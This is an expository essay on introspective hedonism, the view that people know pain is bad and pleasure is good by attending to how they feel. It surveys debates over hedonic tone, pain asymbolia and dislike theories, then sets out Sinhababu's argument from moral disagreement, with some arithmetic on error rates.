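# Knowing Good and Bad by How Pleasure and Pain Feel: Phenomenal Introspection and the Epistemic Case for Hedonism

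## The claim that we know good and bad by how pleasure and pain feel

Some philosophers hold that people know pain is bad and pleasure is good by noticing how the two feel. Some of them also say that we know nothing else about value nearly as securely. They therefore accept a form of hedonism in which pleasure is the only thing we have reason to think good in itself, and displeasure the only thing we have reason to think bad in itself.

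The usual example is an injury, such as burning a palm on a hot skillet. A doctor who has never burned a hand can explain what the heat did to the skin, but the injured person learns what the burn feels like by having it. According to these philosophers, the person also learns in that moment that the experience is bad.

In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Andrew Y. Lee turns the example into instructions, telling the reader to heat a skillet on medium for three minutes and press a hand to it for several seconds. While the hand burns, the reader is to ask whether anyone having exactly this kind of experience would be having a bad one, and whether anyone who knew what it felt like would be in a position to know that it was bad. Lee expects the objection that this is not an argument, and concedes that there may be nothing more to say to a reader who burns a hand and still disagrees. Still, the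 exercise isolates the disagreement, since both sides accept that the burn hurts and that the person wants it to stop. They disagree about whether attending to the pain gives people knowledge that something bad is happening, or whether people feel the pain and then add the judgment that it is bad, as evolution and upbringing have disposed them to do.

### What the terms mean

The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like to have it. *Phenomenal introspection* is attending to one's own present experience and forming beliefs about what it is like. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, relies on introspection more heavily than anyone else in this debate, but defines it narrowly. A dreamer can introspect a dream correctly because the resulting beliefs concern only the dream as experienced. For the same reason, nobody can find out by introspection whether an action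 was right or whether a stranger is honest. Sinhababu also distinguishes introspection from guessing at one's own motives, a kind of self-knowledge that psychologists distrust.

*Acquaintance* is direct awareness of an experience or quality, which is different from making a judgment about it. A newborn with colic is presumably acquainted with the pain without judging anything. A frightened patient may make a false judgment by misdescribing a sensation, but the patient's awareness of the sensation can't be false, because it doesn't describe anything. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, writes of direct acquaintance with value in good and bad experiences, while Sinhababu writes of beliefs and how often they are true, so their views are open to different objections.

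*Hedonic tone* is how good or bad an experience feels, on a scale from intense pleasure to intense displeasure. Sinhababu compares it to brightness. Looking at a lemon and looking at a clear sky are very different experiences that are both bright, just as a massage and a promotion are very different experiences that both feel good. Like brightness, hedonic tone is usually mixed with many other features of an experience. From here on, "pain" means pain that hurts. Lee sets aside the rare patients who report a pain sensation that does not bother them, though other philosophers have treated those patients as important.

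*Intrinsic value* is the goodness or badness something has in itself, and *instrumental value* is the value it has because of its effects. Rawlette's example of instrumental value is a piece of cake, which is good because of the pleasure it gives, perhaps minus any harm to the eater's health. Rachels (1998) proposes a sharper test for intrinsic value in *Hedonic Value*, that perfect duplicates cannot differ in it. Rachels accepts the uncomfortable consequence that an exact copy of an intrinsically good pleasure is just as intrinsically good when the worst of tyrants enjoys it.

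Something is *pro tanto* good or bad when it is good or bad as far as it goes, even if other things outweigh it. The pain of a dentist's drill counts against the visit even though the visit is worth making. Lee's claim about the burned hand is only a *pro tanto* claim, so it is no objection that the burn may teach a child to keep away from stoves.

### One source of knowledge, or the only one

The claim that attending to experience is a source of knowledge about value is much weaker than the claim that it is the only source. Lee defends a version of the weaker claim, about what follows from knowing how an experience feels, and leaves open whether introspection is how we know what it feels like. Someone who agrees with Lee about the burn can still believe that friendship and knowledge are also good in themselves, and that we learn this in some other way.

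Sinhababu defends the ambitious claim by arguing that widespread moral disagreement discredits the other ways people form moral beliefs. This leaves only the value of pleasure and displeasure, and whatever follows from it. Hedonism follows only when this argument from disagreement is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "hedonism" can mean a claim about value or a claim about motivation. Sinhababu's argument doesn't depend on the idea that people pursue only pleasure. People plainly pursue other things, and a hedonist about value can accept this.

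The strength of Sinhababu's hedonism varies. The draft with the fullest version of the argument asks readers to doubt other moral facts rather than reject them. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, a shorter and later essay, concludes that pleasure is *probably* the only good thing, which needs more support. The essay compares introspecting value to Galileo's pointing a telescope at Jupiter after it had proved reliable on earthly objects. But the comparison also counts against the stronger conclusion. Before the telescope, nobody could reliably find out whether Jupiter had moons, so the sensible response was to have no opinion rather than infer that there were probably none. If introspection is the only reliable method in ethics, the same agnosticism seems right about everything it cannot detect. Sinhababu does appeal to simplicity, but to support the further claim that pleasure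 and goodness are the same thing.

### The problem of moral knowledge

The motive for relying on how pleasure and pain feel comes from a difficulty about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone judges about them. In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Rawlette's doctoral dissertation under an earlier surname, Hewitt (2008) asks realists what makes anything in the world fit our concept of goodness, and how we could find out which things do. Hewitt adds that realists must also explain why people so often get it wrong, since the history of ethics would be hard to explain if anyone could simply look up the moral facts.

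Non-naturalists believe that a purely descriptive account of the world would leave out value properties. They then have to explain how people, whose senses and instruments respond to descriptive properties, came to be right about value. Some posit a special faculty of intuition, but that explains little.

Naturalists think value is a natural property, so how we detect it is no great mystery in principle. But they have trouble saying which natural property it is and why that property deserves to be called value. Hewitt discusses at length Peter Railton's proposal that a person's good is whatever they would want for themselves with full information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Railton imagines two dehydrated travelers, one who craves clear liquids and one who craves milk. The first soon feels better and the second does not. With better information, the second would have wanted clear liquids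 too. So there is a fact about what was good for the second traveler, and it differed from what they craved.

Hewitt replies that information corrects the craving only because the traveler already has a deeper preference about how things turn out, which information does not correct. Someone whose brain was wired differently might most deeply want their own body to be injured, and on Railton's account injury would then be good for them. The objection seems fair. Moreover, the example of the travelers is convincing because one of them ends up *feeling* better.

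Hewitt's own answer starts from a thought experiment by R. M. Hare, who thought the dispute over objective values was empty. Hare asked readers to imagine two worlds, one with objective values and one in which somebody has annihilated them, while the people in both go on caring about exactly the same things. He thought there was no difference between the two worlds. Hewitt objects that the thought experiment assumes objective value is separate from felt concern, so that one could vanish without changing the other. But people and their experiences are part of the world. If value is a quality of experience, annihilating it would make burns stop feeling awful, and people would notice the difference.

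If Hewitt is right, moral knowledge needs no special faculty, because we know about value in the way we know what yellow looks like. But naturalists still face an old question. Even if a person who is burned is directly acquainted with a quality of the pain, why is that quality badness and not merely unpleasantness?

Rachels responds to a different opponent, the nihilist, who thinks that nothing has value. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that physical processes seem neither good nor bad when one regards them simply as particles in complicated motion. Making one's moral beliefs consistent with one another does not help either, because their consistency is no evidence against someone who rejects them all. To answer the nihilist, one needs evidence for some claim about value that does not presuppose another. Rachels proposes that a severely painful experience gives its subject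 evidence that the experience is bad in some way. This claim is more cautious than Rawlette's or Sinhababu's, because the evidence could in principle be outweighed and the experience need only be bad in *some* way.

### Where the view comes from

The idea that we get our notion of good from pleasure is at least three centuries old. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, first published in 1725, Hutcheson wrote that the pleasure in our perceptions "gives us our first Idea of natural Good". By natural good he meant the kind that belongs to houses, health and vineyards. He thought people perceive moral good through a separate moral sense, which is why we feel differently toward a generous friend than toward a fruitful field. So modern defenders of the view have had to argue that the goodness people find in pleasure is the kind that matters to ethics.

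The recent line of argument begins with Joseph Mendola. In a 1990 passage that Sinhababu quotes, Mendola argued that each moment of experience presents itself as having some degree of intrinsic value or disvalue, or none, and that this is an objective property of the experience. Rachels's thesis followed in 1998. In *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* (2000), Sprigge started from David Hume's principle that every idea derives from some impression, and asked which impression could give us the idea of the intrinsically good. Hewitt finished the dissertation at New York University in 2008. The advisors included Thomas Nagel, a realist about the badness of pain, and Sharon Street, whose antirealism about pain Hewitt attacks in the dissertation.

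A draft of Sinhababu's paper was circulating by October 2009, when Love of All Wisdom's *Is pleasure the only intrinsic good* (2009) summarized it for blog readers. Rawlette turned the dissertation into a book, *The feeling of value* (2016), and argued there that pleasure and pain are instances of value and disvalue, not signs of them. Sinhababu's paper appeared as a chapter, *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024). In it, Sinhababu argues that calling experience "subjective" means that it is internal to the mind, which does not make facts about it depend on anyone's attitudes. Lee's paper is due to appear in an Oxford collection on consciousness. The bibliography *Introspective hedonism* lists most of these works.

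### The links of the argument

The full argument, from the skillet to hedonism, goes roughly as follows. No single author puts it in quite these words.

1. Unpleasant experiences have a felt badness in common, and pleasant ones a felt goodness. Fred Feldman, for one, thinks that pleasures have almost nothing in common as feelings, and that what unites them is an attitude we take toward things.
2. By attending to a burn as it happens, its owner comes to believe that it is bad, and beliefs that people form in this way are mostly true.
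3. The badness in that belief is real badness, the sort that makes a life or the world go worse. A critic will say that "bad" has changed its meaning between "it feels bad" and "it is bad".
4. What holds of one person's burn holds of anyone's, and so everyone's pleasure and pain count. Nobody can introspect a stranger's pain, so this step needs an argument of its own.
5. No other way of forming beliefs about what is good or bad in itself is reliable. Therefore pleasure and displeasure are the only things to which we have reason to ascribe such value.

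Someone who rejects only the claim that there is no other reliable way to know good and bad can still know that pain is bad, but can no longer conclude that hedonism is true. Rejecting the step from feeling bad to being bad leaves almost nothing of the argument, because even a perfectly reliable belief that burns are unpleasant is only a belief about psychology. That step therefore matters most, and its main defenders support it in different ways. Rawlette makes it true by definition. Lee denies that it is a matter of definition and argues that knowing how pain feels is still enough for knowing that it is bad. Sinhababu argues that introspection is reliable about value, as it is about other features of experience, and adds an account of what moral concepts mean.

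The argument starts from having the feeling, so a *value learner*, a system that estimates what people value from data such as their choices and statements, is a good test of it. If people learn that a burn is bad from how it feels, then a system that observes only the flinch and the cry may lack the evidence that matters. Lee similarly suspects that a concept of pain as whatever plays a certain causal role would not be enough for knowing that pain is bad.

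## Whether pain is bad because of how it feels

There are two reasons to doubt that pleasures share a felt goodness and pains a felt badness. Pleasures may have no feeling in common, and pain may be bad only because we want it to stop. If either is true, a person who attends to the pain of a burn may be learning only about their own preferences.

### What pleasures have in common

Doubts that all pleasures share a feeling go back at least to Plato. In the *Philebus*, Socrates points out that a fool gets pleasure from foolish opinions and a wise man from wisdom, and doubts that the word "pleasure" picks out one thing. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* quotes this passage and adds modern examples, including being massaged, scoring a goal, listening to Rachmaninoff and being in love. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) calls the question of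 what makes all such things pleasures the "heterogeneity problem". Heathwood finds no one feeling that they all cause, though that would be the obvious answer. Alan Fuchs, whom Hewitt quotes, also found none when comparing the sound of a rock band with the taste of a great wine.

These reports count against the idea that pleasure is an extra sensation, present alongside the music and the wine, but a defender of hedonic tone need not accept that idea. Shelly Kagan suggested in 1992 that pleasure may be more like the volume of a sound. A trumpet and a drum can both be loud, but nobody hears the loudness as a third sound. Sinhababu compares pleasure with volume as well as brightness. Roger Crisp and Aaron Smuts also think that enjoyable experiences all feel good, and Crisp compares feeling good with being colored. Red and blue are both colors, although they share no further tint. Kahane, in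 *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, makes this comparison for unpleasant experiences.

A hedonist who wants to weigh one person's toothache against another's holiday needs a comparison like the one with loudness, because loudness comes in degrees. Being a color does not come in degrees, since red is no more a color than blue is. The comparison with color is still enough for someone who only wants to explain why burns and nausea are both bad.

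The physiologist Michel Cabanac ran experiments that seem to favor loudness. Subjects rated how pleasant or unpleasant two stimuli were in various combinations, such as sweetness with sourness or cold with fatigue. When they could later adjust one of the stimuli, they tended to choose the level where the sum of their ratings had been highest. The same pattern appeared when they traded the discomfort of cold against the pleasure of a video game, and pain against money. So people can place very different pleasures and pains on one scale, and their ratings predict their choices. Hewitt grants that this does not prove that the scale measures a feeling, since subjects who rated each combination simply by how much they wanted it would have given the same numbers and made the same choices.

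Hewitt also cites Jaak Panksepp's work on social pain. Grief and intense loneliness involve some of the brain pathways that make physical pain distressing, and opiates, which relieve pain, also remove the signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. The shared pathways might make a bereavement and a burn feel alike in some respect, but they could equally well produce a shared urge to escape, so the evidence again fits both theories. Hewitt concludes that introspection must settle the matter, and adds that people overlook what stays constant in their experience because they attend to contrasts. That would explain why Fuchs and Heathwood found no common feeling, but they would also have found none if it didn't exist.

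Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality common to all pleasures and found only a relation to desire. Alexander Bain and Herbert Spencer had identified pleasure with feelings that move us to keep them. Sidgwick objected that the strength of the urge to keep or end a feeling often doesn't match the strength of the feeling. Tickling is hardly painful, yet it makes people squirm to get away, and someone with a dull toothache may stop trying to do anything about it. He therefore defined a pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable, considered merely as a feeling.

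Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, argues that Sidgwick takes a pleasure to be a feeling that *appears* good to have. An appearance, in this sense, is distinct from a belief but gives a belief some support. For example, a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, Sidgwick thought a Stoic could apprehend pleasure as desirable while believing on philosophical grounds that this was an illusion. Shaver argues against Crisp, who suspects that Sidgwick at heart believed in a simple feeling of pleasantness, and against readers who take Sidgwick's "desirable" to mean "desired".

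Shaver thinks this gives hedonists a distinctive argument, since every pleasure comes with some evidence that it is good. But the Stoic is a problem for anyone who wants introspection to provide more than some evidence. A perfectly accurate introspector would learn that a massage seems good, but would still have to decide whether to trust that appearance. Shaver adds that such appearances need not have a distinctive feel. If they don't, it is hard to see how attending to what a massage feels like would reveal them.

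Heathwood's account depends even less on how a sensation feels. The basic idea is that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants to be having it. This is too simple, because someone cleaning a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working. So the person must want the sensation for its own sake. They must also want it while they are having it, since an adult who longs for the taste of a childhood cereal may get exactly that taste and find it much too sweet. Heathwood's final definition is that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring. By wanting, Heathwood means only favoring, so there is nothing odd about wanting what one already has.

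Heathwood's theory easily explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, since wanting something and wanting it not to happen are opposites. It is less obvious how two feelings could be opposites, since middle C on a piano, for example, is not the opposite of a note on a banjo. A defender of hedonic tone can reply that some feelings, such as warmth and cold, lie on opposite sides of a neutral point. This reply seems adequate, though it treats the opposition as basic, while Heathwood explains it.

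Feldman agrees that an attitude unites pleasures, but he offers a counterexample to theories like Heathwood's, on which that attitude is desire. A scientist who studies dizziness spins around to make himself dizzy, at first for his research and later, after giving up the research, for the sake of the dizziness itself. Feldman says that the dizziness may still not be a pleasure. Heathwood replies that anyone who favors a sensation for no further reason is attracted to it, and therefore likes it, and therefore finds it pleasant. He thinks we resist this conclusion only because we can't imagine liking dizziness ourselves. His mother, who finds spicy food painful, would make the same mistake if she inferred that he could not find his vindaloo pleasant.

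The doubtful step in Heathwood's argument is from attraction to liking. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that electrodes implanted in the brain's so-called pleasure centers made people want more stimulation without giving them pleasure. Shaver considers that reading of the studies controversial. If their reading is right, people can want a sensation they do not enjoy, so the step fails.

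If Heathwood is right, the introspective argument faces a serious problem. Two people could have the same sensation while only one of them felt pleasure, so attending to the sensation alone would not reveal whether it was good. Heathwood also notes that a form of hedonism would then be a version of the theory that the good is getting what one wants.

If pleasures differ from other experiences in how they feel but share no single feeling, a hedonist such as Sinhababu can instead propose several kinds of felt goodness, perhaps one for bodily comfort, another for amusement and another for triumph. People could still learn by introspection that each is good. But the hedonist would have to explain what makes these all kinds of *goodness*, and could not answer that we want to have them without adopting Heathwood's theory. Comparing amounts would also be harder, because there might be no common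 scale on which an evening's amusement outweighs a sore back.

### Whether pain is bad because we dislike it

Christine Korsgaard, an antirealist about value, thinks that the painfulness of pain consists in our inclination to fight certain sensations. "Pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it," she says. She points out that people in pain feel better when they lie down or take a tranquilizer. If the painfulness lay in the character of the sensations, neither should help, because the sensations stay the same.

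Sharon Street turns a similar thought into a dilemma for anyone who believes that pain is bad whatever we think of it. Such a realist must say whether a sensation has to provoke a negative reaction to be a pain. If it does not, someone could come to enjoy the sensation, and the realist would have to make the implausible claim that it was still bad. If it does, nothing counts as a pain unless the creature having it is inclined to take it to be bad, so the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude after all.

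Hewitt answers that the reaction is itself a feeling. An ordinary pain includes at least a bodily sensation, such as a dull, constant ache in the jaw, and a feeling of badness. Hewitt agrees with Street that the bodily sensation is not bad by itself, but holds that the feeling of badness is bad because of what it is like, whether or not the person goes on to judge it or react to it. On this view, Korsgaard's tranquilizer works by reducing the feeling of badness while leaving the bodily sensation unchanged.

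Hewitt finds the same structure in disgust. A food that revolts us at first can become a favorite, and Hewitt thinks that its sweetness, texture and smell stay the same while the accompanying feeling changes from bad to good. The example is less clear than it looks, because people who have learned to like olives may find that olives now taste different, and they can't directly compare the taste now with the taste then.

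Street could say that Hewitt has only found out what an evaluative attitude feels like. The feeling of badness would then be the feeling of *taking* something to be bad, which doesn't prove that anything is bad, just as feeling certain doesn't prove that a belief is true. Hewitt replies that such feelings often have no object. People feel low and can't say why, and patients have reported a dread of nothing in particular when surgeons electrically stimulated parts of the temporal lobe. These patients feel awful without taking anything in particular to be bad. This is a good reply to the claim that bad feelings are always judgments about something else, but it is less convincing about the burned hand, where the judgment has an obvious object.

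### Patients who feel pain and do not mind it

Some medical evidence suggests that pain has the two parts Hewitt describes. People who take morphine often say that they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them. Doctors have observed the same effect after lobotomy, which severs connections in the frontal lobes, and after cingulotomy, in which a surgeon makes a small lesion in the anterior cingulate cortex. Philosophers call this effect reactive dissociation. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say that a pinprick hurts, or at least that they feel pain, yet they do not mind it and may laugh or hold out the other hand.

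If we take these reports at face value, the bodily sensation of pain can occur without being bad. That refutes the view that the sensation is bad by itself, but not Hewitt's view. Richard Hall went further and argued that unpleasantness is not a felt quality, because people can have the sensations of a cut or a bruise without finding them unpleasant. This does not follow, because the patients' reports are equally consistent with their having lost a feeling and with their having lost an unfelt attitude.

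Kahane observes that philosophers tend to misdescribe lobotomy patients, who usually make no effort to end their pain but are not clearly indifferent to it. Asymbolia is a clearer case of indifference, but nobody has shown that the patient's whole experience of a pinprick matches an ordinary person's, and the patient's laughter suggests that it does not. The morphine reports have a different advantage, because a person can compare the pain before the drug with the pain an hour later.

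Kahane also describes a patient with the opposite condition. After a different kind of brain lesion, this patient reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder and wanted to avoid it, but could not describe its quality, location or intensity any further. Kahane takes the case to show that a person can feel unpleasantness with hardly any sensation for it to belong to. Although this is evidence from a single patient, it is awkward for the view that unpleasantness is only an unfelt wish to be rid of a sensation, since the patient was sure the feeling was unpleasant but could barely identify a sensation to be rid of.

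### Dislike as part of the experience

Many philosophers infer from these cases that pain is bad because we dislike it, and then that its badness has nothing to do with how it feels. Kahane accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows, because dislike can itself be an experience, as fear and longing can. On Kahane's Experiential Dislike Theory, the state of having a sensation and disliking it is bad because of what it is like. This is close to Hewitt's view, except that Kahane does not require all suffering to contain one recognizable feeling.

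Whether we call the suffering bad or say that we simply want the sensation to end affects what we have reason to do about pain at other times. If a pain is bad because someone wants it to stop, then a person who does not now care about next week's toothache has no reason now to prevent it, whereas if suffering is a bad state to be in, that person has a reason to call the dentist.

Kahane's main argument is that two people with exactly the same total experience could not differ in whether they were suffering. Otherwise someone could have the same experience as a person suffering excruciating pain and be enjoying it, which Kahane thinks makes no sense. A critic may answer that dislike merely alters the sensation, so that suffering feels different but isn't bad because of how it feels. Kahane replies that this doesn't explain how dislike would alter the sensation, and that we feel ordinary fears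 and desires without any such mechanism.

Another argument is that people know whether they are suffering, except perhaps in unusual cases, but are much less reliable about their own desires. Someone can want a job, for example, and discover on getting it that it was the wrong one. If suffering consisted only in having some unfelt desire, people could suffer without knowing it, or believe they were suffering when they were not. Heathwood accepts something close to this about pleasure, allowing that someone may be getting pleasure without knowing it if they haven't noticed the relevant desire.

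Lee considers the same dispute by asking how pain's hurting is related to our disliking it, and finds three possibilities. The most natural is that we dislike pain because it hurts. Then even if our dislike explains why pain is bad, the hurting explains the dislike, so the badness follows from the hurting. Another is that pain hurts because we dislike it. Then dislike explains why pain feels as it does, but pain can still be bad because of how it feels, just as a cake can be sweet because of the sugar and popular because it is sweet.

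Dislike threatens Lee's view only in the remaining case, where hurting and being disliked are independent of each other. Lee asks the reader to recall their most painful experience and imagine someone having exactly the same total experience without disliking it. Lee finds this very hard to imagine, and finds it just as hard to believe that the experience would not be bad for that person. The closest case Lee can picture has the same pain sensation without the feeling of disliking it, which is roughly what the asymbolia patients describe.

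Heathwood's theory could fall under either of the last two possibilities. If favoring and disfavoring are always part of what an experience is like, then our dislike helps make pain feel the way it does, and Lee can agree. If they can occur unfelt, then hurting in Lee's sense and being disliked can each occur without the other. Lee's thought experiment is good but not conclusive evidence that this can't happen. Everyone who has been in terrible pain has also wanted it to stop, so we would struggle to imagine one without the other even if the two were distinct.

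### Enjoyed pains

Some people enjoy the burning of a hot curry or the ache of a deep massage. These cases are a harder test than asymbolia because the person wants the sensation, rather than just not minding it. They also raise a new version of Street's question, which is whether somebody could enjoy felt badness itself, even if it is a quality of experience.

Hewitt says that the same quality of feeling cannot be positive for anyone. On this view, masochists feel both badness and goodness, or perhaps relief from some psychological distress. Similarly, a hot curry would be both painful and pleasant, with the pleasure outweighing the pain, or its heat would no longer be unpleasant to a practiced eater, just as people get used to new tastes. Lee is willing to concede more, allowing that the fact that an experience hurts may not settle whether it is bad to any degree. That may depend on the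 experience's complete character, including the curry's flavor and the company. Even so, Lee thinks that whatever is good about such a pain is at least partly a matter of how it feels.

Bradford (2020), in *The badness of pain*, doubts that the simple view, on which pain is bad because of the feeling of displeasure, can account for both enjoyed pains and pains that do not hurt. One alternative is that displeasure is bad only if the person has a certain attitude toward it, but this gives up the simple explanation of why pain is bad. Bradford instead proposes reverse conditionalism, on which displeasure is bad because of how it feels unless the person's attitude defeats its badness. This proposal implies that colic is bad for a newborn too young to have any attitude toward it, while the alternative implies that it is not. Asymbolia is harder to explain, since those patients are indifferent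 to the pain and do not welcome it. Either indifference also defeats the badness, or the patients feel no displeasure.

In *Subjectivists Should Say*, Hawkins defends a similar view in which attitudes matter even more. Unpleasant sensations are bad for a person unless the person has a contrary attitude, and they are *good* when the person likes, enjoys or values them. *Passé Pains* describes Bradford's proposal as the best existing attempt to account for people who are unbothered by their pains, and offers a new way to keep the claim that pains are bad just because of how they feel. So some of the philosophers who know these cases best still hold that claim, though several have qualified it.

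### Pain as a sign of damage

Some philosophers of mind think that a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body as bad for the person. On this view, the pain in a twisted ankle is something like a perception that the ankle is in a bad state. The theory neatly explains asymbolia, since on this theory patients register the damage but not its badness. Hall asked why being in such a state should itself be bad. A doctor's letter about a tumor also reports something bad, but throwing the letter away does the patient no good. Bain's *Why Take Painkillers?* (2017) defends the theory against this kind of objection and maintains that unpleasantness is bad apart from its effects.

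Mitchell's *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* tests the theory by asking whether another state with the same content is bad to be in. A patient with a broken leg, numb from morphine, thinks "my broken leg is bad for me". This thought represents bodily damage as bad for the patient, as the pain is supposed to do. A visitor might pity the patient for the broken leg, but hardly for the thought. So representing damage as bad is not enough to make an experience bad. Bain replies that pain, unlike thought, represents damage in the way that perception does. Mitchell thinks Bain thereby concedes that the content alone cannot explain the badness, and concludes that it remains unclear whether the theory passes the test. The concession also helps Hewitt and Kahane, because perceiving differs from merely thinking, at least in large part, in having a distinctive feel.

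In *Bad by Nature*, Massin defines a pain as an episode in someone's body that is bad for them in a certain way, which leaves no gap between pain and badness. We do not experience a toothache as painful and then separately as bad, which suggests to Massin that painfulness and badness are one property. Being bad for the person is also what a frozen foot and a sunburned back have in common. Hedonists who rely on introspection will welcome the point about toothache, but they cannot accept the whole theory, because Massin thinks that pains are conditions of the body that do not depend on anyone's experiencing them. Introspection can detect only experiences, so it could not detect this kind of badness any better than it could detect an ulcer.

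### Which of these theories the argument can accept

The introspective argument is incompatible with any of these theories that allows two people to have exactly the same total experience when it is bad for only one of them. If this could happen, neither person could find out whether the experience was bad for them by attending to it, however good their introspection.

Hewitt and Kahane agree that they could not, and Lee thinks we have no good reason to suppose they could. Their disagreements about the details make little difference to the introspective argument, which allows that pain may contain one quality of badness or several, and that these may be feelings of dislike or something that causes dislike. Defenders of the argument can even grant Street and Korsgaard that the bare sensation of a burn is neutral and that only our reaction makes it bad, provided that we feel the reaction. But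 they cannot grant that the reaction is an unfelt preference or, as Austen Clark thinks, merely a disposition to avoid the sensation.

Reverse conditionalism is harder to classify. If the attitude that stops a pain from being bad is itself part of the experience, as a curry eater's relish is, the person can detect both the pain and the attitude by introspection. But people also value pains because of their convictions. Two marathon runners might feel exactly the same in the last mile, though only one believes that the suffering is worth having for its own sake. If that belief is enough to stop the suffering from being bad, introspection of the feeling gives one of them the wrong answer about whether it is bad. Hedonism would also be false, since something other than pleasure and displeasure would have affected how good or bad the believer's state was in itself.

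A hedonist should therefore say that the suffering is equally bad for both runners, and that any pleasure the believer takes in it is a separate good. This is easy to accept about the runners, but harder to accept about a grieving parent who is plainly not enjoying the grief yet would refuse a pill to end it. The hedonist has to say that the grief is still bad for the parent, who either cares more about something else or is mistaken about what is good.

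## Sinhababu's argument from moral disagreement and reliable introspection

If the badness of a burn is part of how the burn feels, a person attending to the burn is well placed to notice the badness. But people can be well placed to notice something and still get it wrong, and a hedonist also has to explain why the belief that the burn is bad deserves more trust than the belief that friendship is good or that betrayal is wrong. Sinhababu argues first that disagreement discredits nearly all our moral beliefs, and then that the belief that pleasure is good survives because it comes from an unusually reliable source.

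### The skeptical argument

Sinhababu sets out the first stage in eight steps. The first four are premises and the others follow from them.

1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about moral questions.
3. Where error about a subject is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that we formed in a reliable way.
4. If error about morality is widespread, we have no reliable way of forming moral beliefs.
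5. Error about morality is widespread (from 1 and 2).
6. We should keep only those moral beliefs that we formed in a reliable way (from 3 and 5).
7. We have no reliable way of forming moral beliefs (from 4 and 5).
8. We should give up all our moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

Sinhababu accepts the first three premises. He thinks introspection of pleasure and displeasure is the only exception to the fourth, and that without this exception we would have no moral beliefs left.

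The first premise assumes that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Philosophers who think that moral judgments express feelings, or that people's values create moral truths, can say that two people disagree without either being mistaken. Sinhababu assumes without much argument that such views are wrong. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, a 2020 poll of 1,785 philosophers, 62 percent of those who answered the question favored moral realism and 26 percent favored anti-realism, so a large minority of philosophers can reject the first premise.

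Sinhababu supports the second premise with an example from the end of the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills his wife's suitors, he and his son Telemachus make twelve servant women help clear away the bodies. Telemachus then hangs the women for being insolent and for sleeping with the suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks these killings worth avenging, and they are a minor episode in a happy ending. Sinhababu adds that many societies, from the ancient world to the twentieth century, have thought genocide permissible or even obligatory, and that people have disagreed just as deeply about slavery, revenge, sex and the treatment of animals.

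Some disputes about what to do are really disputes about facts. Two doctors may agree that they ought to heal the sick but disagree about whether a drug works. Sinhababu doesn't count such cases as moral disagreement, but he thinks they are rarer than they seem, because people often adopt the factual beliefs that suit their moral ones. For example, someone who already thinks men should have authority over women will easily believe that women are less rational.

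The survey of philosophers gives some support to this. On eating animals, 48 percent favored permitting both meat and other animal products, 26 percent rejected only meat, and 18 percent rejected both. Disagreement about whether mammals are conscious can't explain much of this split, since 89 percent thought that some cats are conscious and only 4 percent rejected it. But the philosophers may disagree about other facts, such as whether one shopper's choices affect how many animals farmers raise.

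One might ask of the third premise why other people's mistakes should count against one's own beliefs. Sinhababu answers that this is ordinary induction. Most of us have no direct evidence that we have an appendix, but we infer that we do because doctors have found them in other people. Similarly, someone who knows that human beings are prone to false moral beliefs should expect to have some, even without having found any. In the twelfth century, a person who learned how many incompatible accounts different cultures gave of the origin of the universe would have been wise to have no opinion, at least until astronomers had reliable methods. Investors disagree about which stocks will do best, so it is wise to have no opinion about that either, unless one has a much better source than other investors, such as inside information.

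### How much error disagreement implies

Sinhababu admits that he has no precise way of measuring how much disagreement the argument needs. Some simple arithmetic helps.

Suppose everyone holds one of several mutually exclusive opinions on a question. If no more than a share *m* of people hold any one opinion, then at least 1 − *m* of them are wrong. Of the philosophers who chose exactly one of the three answers about eating animals, about 54 percent chose the most popular one. So at least about 46 percent of them are wrong, whichever answer is true.

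The next step goes from the errors to the process that produced them. Suppose that a process produces a share *s* of all moral beliefs, and that a share *e* of all moral beliefs are false. Other processes produce the remaining 1 − *s*. Even if all the beliefs from those other processes were false, they would account for only 1 − *s* of the total, so the rest of the false beliefs, at least *e* − (1 − *s*), must come from the first process. Dividing by *s* gives the lowest error rate that the process could have:

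(*e* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*

If a process produces 90 percent of all moral beliefs and half of all moral beliefs are false, its error rate is at least (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.44, and at most 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. On yes-or-no questions, the process is about as reliable as tossing a coin. But if a process produces only 5 percent of moral beliefs, the formula for the minimum gives (0.5 − 0.95) / 0.05, or −9. Since this is negative, it sets no lower limit on the error rate, and the process could be right every time or wrong every time.

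Introspection can be reliable even though most moral beliefs come from unreliable sources, because it produces very few moral beliefs. Widespread error is therefore no evidence against introspection or any other source that produces few moral beliefs, so Sinhababu has to argue against the other candidates one at a time.

The arithmetic also doesn't prove that half of all moral beliefs are false. People notice the questions they argue about and take the others for granted. Suppose that people split evenly on one moral question in five and agree about the rest. Disagreement would then guarantee only that at least a tenth of moral beliefs are false, and a process that produced nine tenths of all moral beliefs could still make no errors.

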